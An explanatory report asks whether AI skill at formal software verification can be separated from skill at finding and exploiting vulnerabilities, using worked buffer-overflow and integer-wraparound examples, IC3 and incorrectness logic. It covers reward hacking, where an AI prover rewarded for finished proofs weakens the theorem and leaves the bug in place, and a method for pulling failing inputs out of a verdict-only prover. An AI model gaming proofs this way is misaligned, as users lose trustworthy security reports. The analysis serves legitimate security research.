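# Can skill at software verification be separated from skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities?

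## The question and the terms it needs

Formal verification means proving, by machine-checked logic, that a program meets a stated property on every input the statement covers. Security researchers and attackers look for mistakes in programs that would let an outsider break in, and some of them also build attacks that use those mistakes. Both kinds of work require a close understanding of what code does. It is an open question whether an AI system could be very good at proving software safe and still be poor at breaking it. The answer matters in practice for one family of plans for safe AI.

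That family is called guaranteed safe AI. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues described it as having three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes the effects people will accept, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, lists the approach and includes in it rewriting what a neural network has learned as ordinary code with a proof attached.

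Proof is attractive here because the person who relies on it need not trust whoever wrote it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) builds a programme on this. An untrusted AI writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, a simple checker accepts or rejects the proof, and the hardware refuses to run anything that lacks an accepted proof. If the checker is sound, even a hostile AI cannot get it to accept a false theorem. The paper divides the work into discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and generating the proof, and proposes that people keep control of the specification, with AI assistance.

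Tegmark and Omohundro expected every artificial general intelligence to hack as well as the best human hackers, so they did not assume that the proof writer would be harmless. But the prover has to run before any of the hardened infrastructure exists. If a strong prover can necessarily also be used for strong attacks, its developer holds an attack tool while most software remains unproved, and the computer that hosts the checker is one of the possible targets. Giving the prover to the volunteers who maintain widely used libraries would also give a means of attack to them and to anyone who takes over their accounts. If the skills can be separated, a laboratory could distribute the prover far more freely.

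For decades this was a remote worry, since verifying even a modest program took experts years. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found long-hidden bugs in the process. Several start-ups and OpenAI are pursuing the same goal, according to Cade Metz of The New York Times. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also calls for proofs about the systems around AI, for instance that an agent can operate only within approved systems. The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* dismisses the idea of proving synthetic DNA safe for humans as wildly past the state of the art, but broadly favours using AI to build verified software. This report covers the narrow case of proofs about programs.

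### Bugs, proofs and exploits in one small program

Suppose a function receives a message over a network. The first byte of the message gives a length, n, and the function copies the next n bytes into a block of memory with 16 slots, numbered 0 to 15. It does this with a loop whose counter, i, starts at 0. Each pass writes one byte into slot i and adds 1 to i, and the loop stops when i reaches n. The programmer expected the message to contain a short name and never checked n, which can be as large as 255. If n is 17, the last pass tries to write to slot 16, which does not exist, and the byte overwrites whatever the program stores immediately after the block.

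This is a bug, a defect that makes a program do something its designers did not intend. It breaks memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it is not allowed to use. A bug is a vulnerability if an attacker can use it to break a security property. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities, but memory corruption often is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a type of flaw that can let attackers take control of computer systems. An exploit is the input or program that uses the vulnerability to produce an effect the attacker wants. Here it would be a message whose extra bytes make the server run the attacker's code, whereas a less carefully constructed message would only crash the server.

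A specification is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. For this function, it could be that 0 ≤ i ≤ 15 whenever the loop writes. The message with n = 17 is a counterexample, a concrete input that violates the specification. Adding one line that rejects any message with n > 16 repairs the function.

Proving the repaired version correct requires an invariant, a condition that holds every time execution reaches a given point. At the top of this loop, we can use 0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 16. It holds at the start, when i = 0. If it holds and the loop runs again, then i < n, so i is at most 15 and the write is in bounds. Adding 1 to i still leaves i ≤ n, so the condition holds again. This proves that the write is in bounds for every message, without testing any of them.

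Security researchers also use "invariant" more loosely. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and calls those rules invariants. A web shop that pays the same refund twice breaks such a rule, even though it makes no invalid memory access.

The specification above covers writes but not reads. If a sender claims n = 16 and supplies only three bytes, the repaired loop reads past the end of the message, and the proof is still valid. Choosing what to prove is therefore a separate task from proving it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the harder case of a queue that several processes share. Before proving anything, somebody has to decide whether the property is memory safety or the order in which items come out, whether a request for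 memory can fail, and which operations are indivisible. The paper also cites an example from Cornish and colleagues of how an error in a statement can go unnoticed. An AI translator received the false claim that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right number is 45) and formalized it with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is impossible and the false claim becomes provable.

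A proof assistant is software such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, in which a person or an AI writes a proof and a small trusted core checks each step. The core can check proofs that no person could read. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, he supplied roughly 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" the next day. A solver is more automatic. It searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, or reports that none exist. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses a solver to automate part of the work, though Tegmark and Omohundro note that in complex situations its users still have to supply hints such as loop invariants.

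Fuzzing tests a program without a proof. A fuzzer runs the program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. It supplies the inputs through an entry point, the function through which a test or an attacker passes data to a library. On the unrepaired function, it would soon produce a length far above 16 and quite possibly a crash. A program may still have defects if a fuzzer finds none, since most testing, as Brookings explains, can show that defects are present but cannot prove that they are absent. Fuzzing can also find flaws that a proof didn't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. This revealed a buffer overflow, the same kind of flaw as in the example, in the Lean runtime, the supporting code underneath the verified program.

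### The chain of tasks

The left column below lists the steps for proving the repaired version of the small function safe, and the right column those for exploiting the unrepaired version.

| Proving | Attacking |
|---|---|
| Read the code: the sender sets n, and the loop writes n bytes | Read the code: the sender sets n, and the loop writes n bytes |
| State the property: every write lands in slots 0 to 15 | Suspect a flaw: nothing compares n with 16 |
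| Find the invariant: 0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 16 | Find a failing input: a message with n = 17 |
| Prove that the invariant holds on every pass and implies the property | Judge whether an attacker can reach the flaw: does earlier code filter out long messages? |
| | Build an exploit: fill the surplus bytes so that the program runs the attacker's code |
| | Carry out an intrusion: deliver the message to a live server and use the access |

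Reading the code looks like the same task in verification and in vulnerability finding. Stating a property and suspecting a flaw also look similar, because suspecting a flaw requires some idea of what must never happen. Fuzzers can find crashes with little understanding of the program because it is already clear that a program must not crash. For other bugs, somebody has to work out what correct behaviour would be. Software testers call this the oracle problem, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), a researcher's memoir of moving between the two fields, treats it as the intellectual link between them.

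Finding an invariant and finding a failing input also look related, since both depend on knowing which values n and i can take, and a single search can end in either a proof or a counterexample. Judging reachability has a less obvious counterpart in proving. A proof about one function usually assumes something about its input, and whoever writes down that assumption has to check whether the surrounding code guarantees it. An attacker checks the same thing, looking for a case where the guarantee fails.

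The skills overlap less after that. To build the exploit, the attacker must know what lies beyond slot 15, how the compiler arranged memory and which defences the operating system adds. Someone writing a proof about source code can ignore most of this. However, Anthropic's proofs concerned compiled code, the machine instructions that the processor runs, and a prover working at that level needs some of the same machine knowledge. The intrusion may also involve stealing passwords, moving from one computer to the next and avoiding detection, none of which is part of a proof.

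Years can also pass between an attacker's steps. Sundararajan's *Black October* describes a case in PHP, a language that reportedly runs on about 70% of websites. People suggested as early as 2004 that a certain attack on PHP might be possible, but for some twenty years researchers could not produce a working version. Two security groups using AI then found precise attacks, which the PHP Foundation announced in October 2026.

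### Three senses of "separable"

Two skills are separable in principle if having one does not logically require having the other. For example, the compiler for the programming language Rust enforces a set of rules by rejecting programs that break them, but it cannot write exploits. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that researchers have formally verified that these rules guarantee memory safety. The compiler's own implementation has no such proof. The example is limited because Rust programmers do much of the work themselves by writing code in a form the rules can accept, and because memory safety is only one property among many.

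Two skills are separable in training if a developer can train a model to be strong at one and weak at the other. For example, a company might reward a model only for Lean proofs that pass the checker. If the finished model can prove new programs correct but is no better than a beginner at finding an input that crashes a faulty program, training has separated the skills. The Rust compiler is weak evidence about whether this would happen, because a language model, unlike the compiler, learns from a vast range of text and may pick up general habits of reasoning about code that help with both skills.

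Separability in use means that a deployed system gives users one skill and not the other, whatever the underlying model can do. For example, a website could accept a program and a property and return either a checked proof or nothing. The model behind it might be very good at exploiting vulnerabilities, but visitors would have no way to request an exploit. The skills could be separable in this sense even if they were inseparable in the others. If proving logically required the ability to attack, no training method could separate the two, but the website could still withhold attacks from its visitors. It would not prevent the developer's own staff, or a thief who copied the model, from obtaining them.

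### Where people stand

Some researchers treat verification and exploitation as one skill applied to different targets. *AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) described how to model automatic exploit generation as a formal verification problem. According to a notice about co-author David Brumley's work from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, the software takes "un-exploitability" as the property to check and looks for a path through the program that violates it. On this view, getting better at verification almost by definition means getting better at exploitation too.

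A second position is that verification and bug finding share a core of reading and reasoning about code, but that exploitation takes further skills. Heelan gives this some support in a summary of his *PhD Thesis*. He considers exploit generation too complex to tackle as a single problem, and doubts that the early systems' designs could cope with harder classes of bug and modern defences. Someone who holds this position would expect a strong prover to be a strong bug finder, but would want separate evidence before calling it a strong attacker.

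Others think the skills can be kept apart by design, with the AI writing software and its proof together instead of searching finished code for vulnerabilities. *VeGo* (2026), a paper on teaching verification, credits the formal-methods researcher Chlipala with the point that a proof against a specification doesn't require a list of every possible attack, which a security audit tries to produce. The essay *subversion resistance for free from formal verification* contrasts this with the usual imbalance in security, where an attacker often needs only one vulnerability and the defender has to anticipate them all. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on AI agents that write security software and its proofs together. The argument is most persuasive for new code, but most of the software attackers target already exists and was written without a proof in mind.

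## How the same search produces a proof or a counterexample

The view that verification and exploitation are one skill starts from the definition of safety. A program is safe if no run of it breaks the specification, so refuting a claim of safety requires producing a run that does. Anyone who can settle the question either way can do the verifier's work and at least the first part of the attacker's. Whether this holds for existing provers depends on how they search and what happens when a search fails.

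### A length check that wraps around

The function in the previous section had no length check. A subtler mistake is a check that looks right. Suppose a program copies len bytes into a block of memory with cap slots, the first of which is slot 0, and starts the copy at slot off. Before copying, it tests whether

off + len ≤ cap

This condition is correct in ordinary arithmetic, because the last byte lands in slot off + len − 1. But the program stores its numbers in 32 bits, so they run from 0 to 2^32 − 1. When a sum exceeds that limit, the processor keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which amounts to subtracting 2^32. Take cap = 64, off = 16 and len = 2^32 − 8. The true sum is 2^32 + 8, but the program computes 8, and the check passes. The copy then fills slots 16 to 63 with the first 48 bytes and writes the 49th past the last slot.

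A solver can find such values without running the program. The query asks for two 32-bit numbers, off and len, that satisfy

(off + len) mod 2^32 ≤ 64 and off + len > 64

where the second sum has a 33rd bit available and so does not wrap. The first condition means that the check passes, and the second means that the copy runs past the end. The pair off = 16, len = 4,294,967,288 satisfies both, and so do a great many others. For every value of off, exactly 65 values of len pass the check, which makes about 279 billion passing pairs, and only 2,145 of those stay inside the block. Ordinary users never notice because they send small numbers. A tester who drew pairs at random would get past the check about once in 66 million attempts.

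The repaired check is

off ≤ cap and len ≤ cap − off

The proof that the repair works is short. If off ≤ cap, the subtraction cannot go below zero, so the 32-bit result is the true difference. The check also requires len to be no larger than that difference, so the true sum off + len is at most cap, and the last byte lands in slot cap − 1 or earlier. This holds for every cap. With the repaired check, the same solver query has no solution, and a solver's report that none exists amounts to a proof for cap = 64. The repair needs both halves, because without off ≤ cap an attacker could choose off = 65, the subtraction 64 − 65 would wrap to 2^32 − 1, and every len would pass.

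### Hoare triples and incorrectness triples

Logicians have a notation for each of the two results. In 1969 Tony Hoare introduced the triple {P} C {Q}, in which C is a program and P and Q describe its state (the values of everything it stores) before and after it runs. The triple is true if every state that C can reach from a state in P lies in Q. O'Hearn reversed the direction in *Incorrectness Logic* (2020). His triple [P] C [Q] is true if C can reach every state in Q from some state in P.

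For the buffer, let P be "cap = 64", with off and len free to take any value, let C be the check followed by the copy, and let Q be "no byte has landed outside slots 0 to 63". The Hoare triple is false for the original check and true for the repaired one. An incorrectness triple for the bug would be false if its end description were only "a byte has landed outside", because that includes impossible states, such as one with off = 16, len = 5 and a byte outside. Adding cap = 64, off = 16 and len = 2^32 − 8 makes the triple true, as long as we track only cap, off, len and whether a byte has landed outside.

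The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} is false if and only if [P] C [R] is true for some non-empty set of states R that lies entirely outside Q. If the Hoare triple is false, C can reach some state outside Q from a state in P, and we can take R to be the set containing only that state. Conversely, if [P] C [R] is true for such an R, C can reach every state in R from a state in P. Since R is non-empty and lies outside Q, the Hoare triple is false.

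Möller, O'Hearn and Hoare's *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* defines both Hoare triples and incorrectness triples using one set, all the states that program C can reach from P. A Hoare triple requires Q to contain that set, and an incorrectness triple requires Q to lie within it. A verifier may therefore overestimate what a program can do but must not omit any reachable state, whereas a bug finder may omit reachable states but must not include unreachable ones. According to *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023), if the states in Q are error states, a true incorrectness triple guarantees that the alarm is real. *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* opens with Hoare's 2009 remark that his "basic mistake was to set up proof in opposition to testing".

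The equivalence extends to security properties that no single run can violate. In *An Under-Approximate Relational Logic Heralding Logics of Insecurity, Incorrect Implementation & More*, Murray (2020) reasons about pairs of runs to treat non-interference, the requirement that two runs with the same public inputs end with the same public outputs, whatever secrets the program holds. A program leaks exactly when two runs that start with the same public values can end with different public values. Murray checked his results in the proof assistant Isabelle.

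Other researchers have put both kinds of reasoning into one system. *Outcome Logic* (Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva, 2023) gives the example of a program that requests memory and writes to it without checking whether the request succeeded. A Hoare triple can state that the program either finishes or crashes, but that is also true of a program that never crashes, so it does not establish a bug. Outcome Logic adds a way to state that both outcomes occur. The paper proves that for every false claim in the logic, a true claim in the same logic refutes it. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (Dardinier and Müller, 2023) proves a similar result for claims about any number of runs at once. *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026) gives a small example of a refutation in another system that supports both kinds of reasoning. Its program can reach 0, 2 and 1000 from the starting values 0 and 999, which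 violates the specification that the result is never 2.

Zimmerman and DiVincenzo (2024), in *Gradual Exact Logic*, connect the two triples through a third, which holds when Q is exactly the set of reachable states. They also observe that verifiers for partly specified programs and bug finders built on incorrectness logic operate quite similarly in practice. They call their results preliminary because their small language has no loops, method calls or dynamically allocated memory.

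These theorems concern which claims are true and don't address how hard it is to find the evidence. In their proof, for example, Zilberstein and colleagues reason that if a claim is false, some starting point must violate it, and they take that starting point as given. Someone could know the theorem thoroughly and have no idea that 2^32 − 8 is the number to try. The skills overlap in practice only if some procedure ends in either a proof or a failing input when nobody knows in advance which it will be.

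### Bounded model checking and IC3

The single solver query above is such a procedure for one call of one function, but it is not enough for a server that handles many messages in turn. Suppose the sender supplies only `len` and the program keeps track of `off`, setting it to 0 at the start and adding `len` after each copy so that each message lands after the previous one. With the original check, one message alone can no longer do any harm, because 0 + `len` does not wrap. But two messages can do harm if the first has 16 bytes, which moves `off` to 16, and the second claims 2^32 − 8 bytes, which gets through as before.

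Bounded model checking handles this by fixing a number of steps, k. The checker writes k copies of the program's step into one formula and uses a solver to look for inputs that break the specification within those steps. The solver finds none for k = 1, but for k = 2 it returns two message lengths, for example 16 and 2^32 − 8. On a safe program it finds nothing for any k, but each result covers only runs up to that length. The checker could stop after about 2^32 steps, because `off` has only that many possible values and the shortest failing run never needs to repeat one, but a formula with four billion copies of the step is far beyond any solver. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* therefore describes the method as strong at finding counterexamples but "practically incomplete".

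Bradley's algorithm IC3, also called property-directed reachability, avoids the long formula. *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* describes a search that ends with either an invariant strong enough to prove the property or a counterexample trace. IC3 keeps a series of sets of states, called frames and labelled F0, F1, F2 and so on. F0 holds the starting states. Each later frame Fi holds every state the program can reach within i steps, and usually many that it cannot reach at all. To prove the property, IC3 removes unreachable states from the frames until they are tight enough for a proof.

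Consider the half-finished repair, len ≤ cap − off, in the version where the program keeps off itself. In simplified form, the search goes like this:

1. F0 contains the single state off = 0. F1 begins as the set of all states in which no byte has gone astray, with off completely unrestricted.
2. IC3 asks a solver whether any state in F1 can break the property in one step. The answer is yes: with off = 65, the subtraction wraps, and a one-byte message lands in slot 65. Bradley's term for such a state is a counterexample to induction. It is a reason why the proof does not yet work, and may or may not be a real bug.
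3. IC3 asks whether the program can get to off = 65 from F0. It cannot, because at off = 0 the check admits at most 64 bytes. IC3 could now delete that one state, but more than four billion similar ones would remain. It looks instead for a broader condition that excludes off = 65 and also holds after the next step. The condition off ≤ 64 does this.
4. No state left in F1 can break the property. IC3 opens F2 and tests whether off ≤ 64 carries over. It does, because from any off ≤ 64 the check admits at most 64 − off bytes. F1 and F2 are now identical, so off ≤ 64 is an invariant and the program is safe.

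An implementation that works on individual bits would build off ≤ 64 from several narrower conditions, but the search would proceed similarly.

On the original check, the search begins the same way but ends in a counterexample. The solver returns a state such as off = 16, from which a message of claimed length 2^32 − 8 breaks the property. IC3 then checks whether the program can reach off = 16 and finds that a 16-byte message takes it there from off = 0. Because off = 0 is a starting state, the backward search now has a complete failing run. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026) describes the output in this case as the verdict "UNSAFE" together with an initial state and the sequence of inputs that leads to the violation.

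| Check | Sender chooses off | Program keeps off, starting at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| off + len ≤ cap | Unsafe: off = 16, len = 2^32 − 8 | Unsafe: messages of 16 and 2^32 − 8 bytes |
| len ≤ cap − off | Unsafe: off = 65, len = 1 | Safe: off ≤ cap is an invariant |
| off ≤ cap and len ≤ cap − off | Safe | Safe |

The middle row shows the hard step for IC3. Solvers answer the individual queries quickly, but finding a condition as broad as off ≤ 64 is harder. Sometimes conditions can only be proved together. In Bradley's example, two numbers, x and y, both start at 1, and every pass replaces both with their sum. Neither x ≥ 0 nor y ≥ 1 can be shown to hold after a pass without assuming the other, but the two can be proved together. IC3 handles many such cases by pushing groups of conditions forward from frame to frame. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large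 Language Models* (2026) and *CIll* (2026) use language models to help with invariants, an early example of AI systems that learn from failed proofs.

IC3 is the best evidence in this section that proving and bug finding can be one activity. Its central step is to check whether the program can reach a suspicious state, which is also what a bug hunter checks. Bradley presents it as both a prover and a bug finder. He also reports that it is often slower than bounded model checking at finding bugs, although industrial users have found deep bugs with it that other formal techniques missed. So even though IC3 does both jobs, engineers who only want to find bugs may prefer bounded model checking, which is poor at proofs.

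### From verdicts to a failing input

Suppose a prover tells its user only whether a program is "safe" or "unsafe", and is always right. The user can still find bugs from these answers, using a standard technique that computer scientists call a search-to-decision reduction.

In the version where the sender chooses both numbers, an input consists of 64 bits, 32 for off and 32 for len. The user submits the function with the original check and learns that it is unsafe. The user then adds a line at the top that rejects every input whose first bit is 1, and submits the function again. If the verdict is still "unsafe", some failing input starts with 0. If it is "safe", all the failing inputs start with 1, and the user changes the line to reject inputs that start with 0 instead. Either way, the user now knows the first bit of a failing input, and at least one failing input still gets through. The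 user repeats this for each remaining bit. After 64 further queries, only one input still gets through, and it must fail.

On this function, the first 31 of these queries return "unsafe", so the first 31 bits of off are 0. The next query tests off = 0, where the sum cannot wrap, so it returns "safe" and off must be 1. With off = 1, the sum wraps only if len has its largest possible value, so each of the remaining 32 queries returns "safe" and sets a bit of len to 1. The result is off = 1 and len = 4,294,967,295, which differs from the earlier failing input but is equally valid.

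Finding a failing n-bit input takes about n queries. The example takes about 64, whereas trying every input would take about 18 billion billion runs. A 128-byte message would take about 1,024 queries. The user needs no knowledge of security. For an ideal prover like this, then, proving correctness and finding failing inputs are inseparable in principle. As long as users may edit the programs they submit, a developer could not separate the two in use just by hiding the counterexamples.

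### When the prover has no answer

Real provers do not always return "safe" or "unsafe". They can run out of time or memory, encounter a language feature they do not support, or lack the invariant they need. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) tested C++ programs written by AI models and by people, using both ESBMC, a bounded model checker, and sanitizers, which add checks to a program to flag faults such as buffer overflows while it runs. The sanitizers flagged 657 programs. ESBMC gave no verdict on 438 of these because it timed out on 290, could not parse 145 and stopped with an error on 3. It returned "SUCCESS" for another 99, which can happen when the bound is too short or when the two tools check for different faults. ESBMC flagged the remaining 120.

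A missing proof is therefore weak evidence of a bug. Some tools handle large programs by searching a simplified copy that tracks only a few facts, such as whether off ≤ cap. The copy may allow runs that the program does not, so these tools can also report failing runs that are not real. The algorithm in *IC3 Modulo Theories via Implicit Predicate Abstraction* (2013) replays each failing run on the original system and reports the property false only if the replay succeeds.

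Getting no answer from the prover is especially harmful to the bit-by-bit procedure, because one wrong turn leads into a region with no failing inputs. Suppose the prover settles each query correctly with probability 99%, independently of the others. It gets through 64 queries without a mistake a little over half the time, and through 1,024 queries about three times in 100,000. These estimates are somewhat too pessimistic, since each bit the user fixes makes the next query easier, and the last few queries amount to running the program on a handful of inputs. The user can also run the program on the final input and, if it does not fail, start again with the bits in another order.

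Withholding counterexamples offers less protection as provers improve, because the functions left unproved are more likely to have bugs. For example, ten of 1,000 functions might have a bug, and a prover might return either a correct proof or nothing. If it can prove half of the safe functions, it returns nothing for about 505, and only 2% of those have a bug. If it can prove 99% of the safe ones, it returns nothing for about 20, and half of those have a bug. At 99.9%, ten of the remaining eleven do. The numbers are invented, but the trend doesn't depend on them. Someone looking for vulnerabilities could use a very strong prover as a filter and examine the few remaining functions by other means, though a weak prover's list would be close to worthless for this.

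A function can also lack a proof even when the complete program has no flaw. The half-finished repair, `len ≤ cap − off`, can't be proved safe on its own because it fails at `off = 65`. Whether that matters depends on who sets `off`, and it is harmless in the server that keeps `off` itself. Software engineers care whether a bug depends on how the procedure is called. Zilberstein and colleagues discuss manifest errors, which occur however the rest of the program uses the faulty procedure. Incorrectness logic needs an extra check to recognise these errors, they note, because it establishes only that some starting state leads to the error, while the reader of a bug report wants to know which starting states are sufficient to cause it.

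### One path against all paths

One pair of numbers is enough to show that the original check is faulty, but an argument that the repaired check is sound has to cover all 2^64 pairs. Möller and colleagues describe how the rules of the two logics reflect this difference. When a program can take either of two branches, an incorrectness proof may follow only one, while a Hoare proof must deal with both. A bug finder therefore needs only one of the more than a billion paths through a program with 30 such choices in a row.

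Loops follow the same pattern. A bug finder may run through a loop a few times and report what it sees. A proof in Hoare logic can't rely on a few passes, because the next one might do something different, so the prover needs an invariant. This also gives the verifier an advantage, since one invariant can cover billions of passes at once, while someone who runs the loop step by step may never reach a bug that appears only after two million. Similarly, the three-sentence proof of the repaired check covers every value of off, len and cap without listing any.

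Some violations can't be exposed by a single run. Zilberstein and colleagues discuss a function that should be able to shuffle a list into any order. If it can never produce one of the orders, no individual output is wrong, so exposing the fault requires a proof that the missing order is impossible. Dardinier and Müller discuss a similar security property, generalized non-interference, for programs that make random choices. Suppose a program adds a random number from 0 to 9 to a secret that is either 0 or 1, and publishes the sum. An output of 10 reveals that the secret is 1, but only because no run with the secret 0 can produce 10, which is a claim about all such runs. Finding a violation of properties like these therefore requires proving something as well. Memory safety, the property that matters most for the attacks in this report, is simpler because one bad run is enough to show a violation.

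No prover can prove every safe program safe, although running an unsafe program on every input, for longer and longer, will eventually reveal a violation. Suppose such a prover existed. Take any program M that makes no illegal writes, and add an illegal write after its last line. The new program is unsafe if M finishes and safe if M runs forever. Running the new program would reveal the first case, and the prover would reveal the second. Together they would decide for every such M whether it finishes, and it follows from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no method can do this.

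Turing's result assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, and on a finite system IC3 must in principle reach an answer. This guarantee has little practical use, because a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states. Provers for ordinary software must fail to verify some safe programs, and their designers choose how often this happens. The Rust compiler is useful for proving memory safety but poor at locating bugs, because many of the programs it rejects would have run without trouble.

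### Solver witnesses in AI-written code

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave 500 programming tasks to seven language models and ran their tool, COBALT, on the resulting 3,500 pieces of code. COBALT reported at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of them. For 1,055 findings, the solver Z3 also produced a witness, a concrete set of values that triggers the fault. The remaining findings were based on matching patterns in the code.

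Their leading example closely resembles the faulty length check. A program requests n × 4 bytes to store n whole numbers of four bytes each. If n is 2^30 + 1, the product is 2^32 + 4, which wraps to 4. The program gets four bytes and treats them as room for more than a billion numbers. COBALT first searches the code for such a request with no check on n, then uses Z3 to look for a 32-bit n with n × 4 < n after wrapping. Z3 returns a value such as 2^30 + 1.

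Blain and Noiseux call these flaws "formally proven exploitable", which claims too much. The query leaves n free, so a witness shows that the multiplication can wrap, but not that a caller can ever supply such an n. As they describe it, the formula contains nothing else from the program, and it has a solution for every element size above one byte. The pattern search therefore determines which programs are flagged. The query for the length check earlier in this section was more informative because it included the program's own check and had no solutions once that check was correct. The result also depends on the 32-bit assumption. On most current computers, C does this multiplication in 64 bits, where 2^30 + 1 causes no wrap.

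They also picked seven findings by hand and ran a small test program for each, and six produced a fault. Four were memory faults: two writes past the end of a block, one read outside a block and one impossibly large memory request. In the other two, they recovered a six-letter password from its weakly protected stored form and extracted a test database through a malicious query. The seventh test, an attempt to write a file outside its permitted folder, failed because Python blocked it. The tests confirm that several of the patterns can cause real damage, but seven hand-picked cases cannot show how many of the 1,055 would. The two authors founded the company that makes COBALT, and their report that six other tools missed 88 of 90 solver-backed findings assumes that COBALT's own results are correct.

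A smaller experiment in the paper bears more directly on whether skills can be separated. Blain and Noiseux took 89 solver-backed flaws from an earlier round with five models and asked each model to review its own flawed code for vulnerabilities. The models identified 70 of the flaws, so when asked, they could recognise most of the mistakes they had made while writing.

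## What AI provers find when a proof fails

A first attempt to prove something about existing code usually gets stuck, and the prover, whether a person or an AI system, has to work out why. The prover may lack an invariant or a lemma (a smaller fact, proved separately, that the main proof relies on), the specification or its assumptions may be wrong, or the code may be wrong. Verification turns into bug finding when the prover has to tell these causes apart.

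### One stuck proof, three explanations

For example, a program might expand a compressed file into a block of 64 slots, numbered 0 to 63. The variable pos is the index of the next free slot and starts at 0, and room is the count of free slots and starts at 64. Each command in the file is either a "single", which writes one byte, or a "pair", which writes the same byte twice, and the program updates pos and room to match. It keeps reading commands until the file ends or room is 0. The specification requires every write to land in slots 0 to 63.

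A prover begins with an arbitrary pass through the loop and can assume only that room is not 0. That allows pos = 64 and room = 5, where a single would write to slot 64. But the program never reaches that state, because every command adds to pos exactly what it takes from room. The missing invariant is pos + room = 64. With it, room ≥ 1 implies pos ≤ 63, so singles are safe.

The proof still fails for pairs. A pair also writes to slot pos + 1, which is in bounds only if room is at least 2, and the prover has shown only that room is at least 1. The remaining case is pos = 63 with room = 1. No invariant can exclude this case because the program can reach it: a file with one single and 31 pairs fills exactly 63 slots. One more pair writes to slots 63 and 64, and slot 64 is out of bounds. It also subtracts 2 from room when room is 1, which in 32-bit arithmetic gives 2^32 − 1. The program then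 behaves as if it had about four billion free slots and keeps writing until the file ends.

Whether this is a bug depends on code that the prover has not looked at yet. Another function may read every file first and reject any that would expand to more than 64 bytes. If so, the decompressor is safe where it is used, and the specification is missing the assumption that the file expands to at most 64 bytes. Adding that assumption completes the proof, because it rules out a pair at pos = 63, which would bring the total to 65 bytes. The prover must also show that every caller of the decompressor runs the check first. If any caller doesn't, or if there is no such check, the code is wrong and should be changed to stop when a pair arrives and room is below 2.

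A specification can also demand too much. If it required the program to fill all 64 slots, a file with only ten singles would be a counterexample, even though short files are acceptable.

A prover can work through most stuck proofs in the same way:

1. Find values of the variables that fit everything proved so far but break the goal.
2. Try to construct a run that leads from the start to those values. If there seems to be none, find out why, state the reason as an invariant and prove it.
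3. If there is such a run, execute the real program on its input. If nothing goes wrong, the mathematical description of the program is inaccurate.
4. If the program does fail, read the surrounding code to see whether that input can ever arrive. If it can't, add the missing assumption and prove that every caller satisfies it.
5. If it can arrive, repair the code and resume the proof.

Attackers also do the second and fourth steps, when they look for a failing input and when they judge whether they can reach a flaw. A prover that could not do these steps would waste effort searching for invariants that do not exist. This is the main reason to expect a good prover of existing code to be good at finding bugs. It is a much weaker reason to expect it to be good at writing exploits, because the prover can move on to the repair as soon as a file with 33 commands makes the program fail.

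### Proofs that leave the bug in place

An easier way to finish the stuck proof is to assume that a pair never arrives when room is 1. The proof assistant will accept the proof, because the theorem is true under that assumption, but the bug will still be there. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem this way instead of finding the bug.

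There is also evidence that AI systems often get statements wrong. Cornish and colleagues found silent corrections like the one in their 3^x example in every specially trained translator they tested. The translators that were best at formalizing correct statements made these corrections most often. In another study, an agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original, so at least 29% passed the checker with the wrong meaning. In a third study, language models wrote specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs and some rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures.

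A company could train a model only on accepted proofs and get a prover that is poor at finding bugs, because the model has learned to add assumptions that rule them out. This would separate the two skills in a sense, but the proofs would be worthless for security. If someone else sets the statement to be proved and the prover isn't allowed to change it, the prover has to deal with the bug.

The description of the program can also be wrong. Unless a tool translates the code mechanically, the AI writes its own model of it, and according to Tolmach and Klaus, that model may omit an error path and the proof can still succeed. They cite the benchmark SysMoBench, whose developers asked Claude to model the database etcd in TLA+, a language for describing systems with many interacting parts. Etcd uses Raft, a published method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude returned essentially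 the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. A model of another system, ZooKeeper, kept outdated votes that the real code overwrites. Descriptions written by leading AI models scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the code.

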